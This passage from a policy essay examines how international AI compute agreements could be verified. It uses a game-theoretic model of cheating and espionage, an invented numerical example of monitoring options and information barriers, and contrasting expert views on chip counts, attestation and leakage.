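where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is what both sides together save by not racing, G is the host's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat. The inspecting party keeps the deal if E, its gain from exploiting what it has learned, is small enough:

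E ≤ S − (λG − k)

The savings from the deal therefore have to cover both sides' temptations.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Two states save 100 units by not racing. A secret training program at the example site would cost the host 10 units and have a 20 percent chance of success in any quarter. If it succeeded, the host would gain 450 units. The host's temptation is 0.2 × 450 − 10, or 80 units. Monitoring must therefore catch at least 75 percent of unfinished attempts, and the secrets it reveals must be worth no more than 20 units to the rival.

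| Monitoring | Chance of catching an attempt | Value of leaked secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 40 percent | 0 | The host cheats |
| Chip counts | 60 percent | 12 | The host cheats |
| Chip counts and full logs | 75 percent | 30 | The rival exploits the secrets |
| Chip counts, full logs and cabling plans | 85 percent | 45 | The rival exploits the secrets |
| The same evidence behind an information barrier | 80 percent | 10 | A deal is possible |

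Without the barrier, every option fails. The barrier removes most of the leakage, though inspectors catch slightly less than they would with full access because they cannot follow up suspicious details. But if the host thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the barrier secretly passes everything on, the expected value of the leaked secrets rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 45, or 20.5 units, and the deal fails again. Hostile testing matters because it can lower that estimate.

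Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone notices as soon as secret arming succeeds. But a secretly trained model could stay hidden, so a real AI agreement would need better monitoring than the example suggests.

They tested their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The superpowers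 accepted inspections under the INF Treaty once they judged the risk to their secrets relatively mild.

These cases fit the theory well, but a historian could explain some of them differently. Each also had other causes, and Coe and Vaynman could not directly measure how much either side feared espionage.

### Between missile silos and fermenters

The two requirements are much harder to meet for some technologies than for others. Daley's contrast between missile silos and fermenters comes from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, it is deeply integrated into industry, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. Daley cautions that ordinary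 politics, including disputes over export controls and defensive research, also helped to block one.

Daley puts AI computing uneasily between the two. Its position depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on the number of chips in large clusters is closer to the silo case, because inspectors can count hardware without knowing its purpose. A rule about what those chips compute is much closer to biotechnology, because the same rack can run a commercial service and later analyze intelligence. The US Army's plan to combine commercial and military computing on its bases would move even simple chip counts closer to the biotechnology case.

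In Coe and Vaynman's model, a higher limit is also easier to verify. They point out that an agreement allowing a state 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a single hidden weapon changes the balance less. Similarly, under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, inspectors could overlook small discrepancies that could conceal an entire forbidden run if the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>. But developers could also legally build more capable models under the higher limit.

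### Four judgments about the remaining risk

The most hopeful views about engineering come from Baker and colleagues and from Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues argue that checks that protect secrets may be especially feasible for large-scale AI, although researchers have worked on them seriously for only a few years. A computation is easier to check this way than a warhead or a fermenter, because a machine can repeat it and report only one word. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which makes their proposals harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

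The tools are not ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort, and does not expect commercial products to provide the secrecy that states demand in arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial chip attestation and attestation that could withstand an attack by a state. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. But visits by people also leak the most, so an early agreement, which would rely on them more, would expose the host more than a later one.

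Scher and colleagues, who drafted the 2025 agreement, would accept more leakage because they fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, which would be far worse than a stolen model or a better list of targets. Their limits would also make some stolen secrets less useful, since a rival that learned how to train a stronger model could not legally carry out a training run above the cap. A government that shares their estimate of the danger has good reason to accept the leaks, but one that doesn't will mainly see the certain harm from them. Even a government that shares their fears has to limit the other side's temptation to exploit the secrets, because the danger would return if espionage caused the agreement to collapse.

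In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would exploit any agreement. They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so they argue that rules that slow everyone down would help it catch up. They add that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. As a warning, they cite Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which later helped states build weapons.

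Their argument about enforcement is the strongest of these. An American company that received an illegal order to hide a training run could go to court, and its staff could talk to reporters. A Chinese company would have far fewer options, so the United States would depend more on inspections than China would. Their case against verification is weaker. They write that computing hours, model weights, talent and electricity don't lend themselves to inspections or ceilings, but inspectors can count chips and measure power, even if they can't see what a model will be used for. A note to the article discloses that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the authors, who then edited it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

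Coe and Vaynman's theory is a partial reply. If monitoring detects cheating at once and the side doing the monitoring responds, it does not matter whether the rival intended to cheat from the start. This does not hold if detection is slow or nobody responds, and Dodge and Hochberg expect both.

Daley worries that improving monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, though he does not oppose monitoring itself. He describes a cycle in which a nervous host restricts its data and the inspecting party asks for more access. Domestic politicians, generals and officials whose support the agreement needs can add to the pressure by citing any remaining uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Better AI speeds up the cycle further by helping cheaters hide. His history of the test-ban talks includes an example of how doubt can grow. It was physically possible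 for a state to muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban assumed the easiest conditions for the cheater and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying.

An information barrier interrupts the cycle if the host can confirm that the barrier leaks little and the inspecting party can confirm that it works. Daley's own proposals aim only to slow the cycle. He has no data on how strong the cycle would be for AI, because no government has yet begun negotiating access.

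### The facts on which they disagree

The harm from a leak depends heavily on how quickly the stolen know-how loses value. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. If everyone improves at that pace, a stolen method that makes training three times as efficient puts the thief about a year ahead of where it would otherwise be, because by then it would probably have discovered something as good on its own.

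In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 45 units of leaked secrets are training methods that lose two thirds of their value each year, and the other 15 are military facts that keep their value. If inspectors could see the evidence only after a year, the leak would be worth 25 units, still above the limit of 20. After two years, it would be worth about 18. But inspectors cannot use evidence that arrives two years late to stop a training run that takes hours or weeks. Delay therefore works best for records that inspectors need only for confirming an earlier finding.

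An agreement could also make know-how more valuable and keep it valuable for longer. If a treaty caps training runs, developers can no longer get ahead by using more computing power, so they depend mainly on more efficient methods. Restrictions on research would slow the discovery of new methods, so a stolen one would stay useful for longer. A company under a strict treaty may therefore have more reason to guard its algorithms than it has today. That would weaken the case for accepting leaks unless the treaty also stopped thieves from using what they stole.

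Military facts stay sensitive for longer, and the disagreement about them is over how much rivals already know. An inspection gives away little if American and Chinese intelligence services can already find every large cluster and identify the halls used for defense work, but much more if they can't. Neither government will say whether they can, and outside researchers cannot find out.

The case for a deal also depends on whether a lead in AI can last. Daley argues for monitoring on the assumption that neither side expects a small lead to turn into a permanent advantage. In that situation, both benefit from early warning of the other's progress. A leading government that expects the winner to stay ahead for good has little reason to warn its rival, even if inspections leak nothing. Dodge and Hochberg write as though the lead is worth protecting, while Scher and colleagues think that whoever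 wins the race may lose control of what they build.

No test will remove all of these disagreements, and technical evidence has never fully settled how much verification is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. For the example site, two governments could write down before the first visit how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how soon and with what probability, and how many bits each check may reveal. Anyone who later wanted more or less access would have to justify the change with test results.
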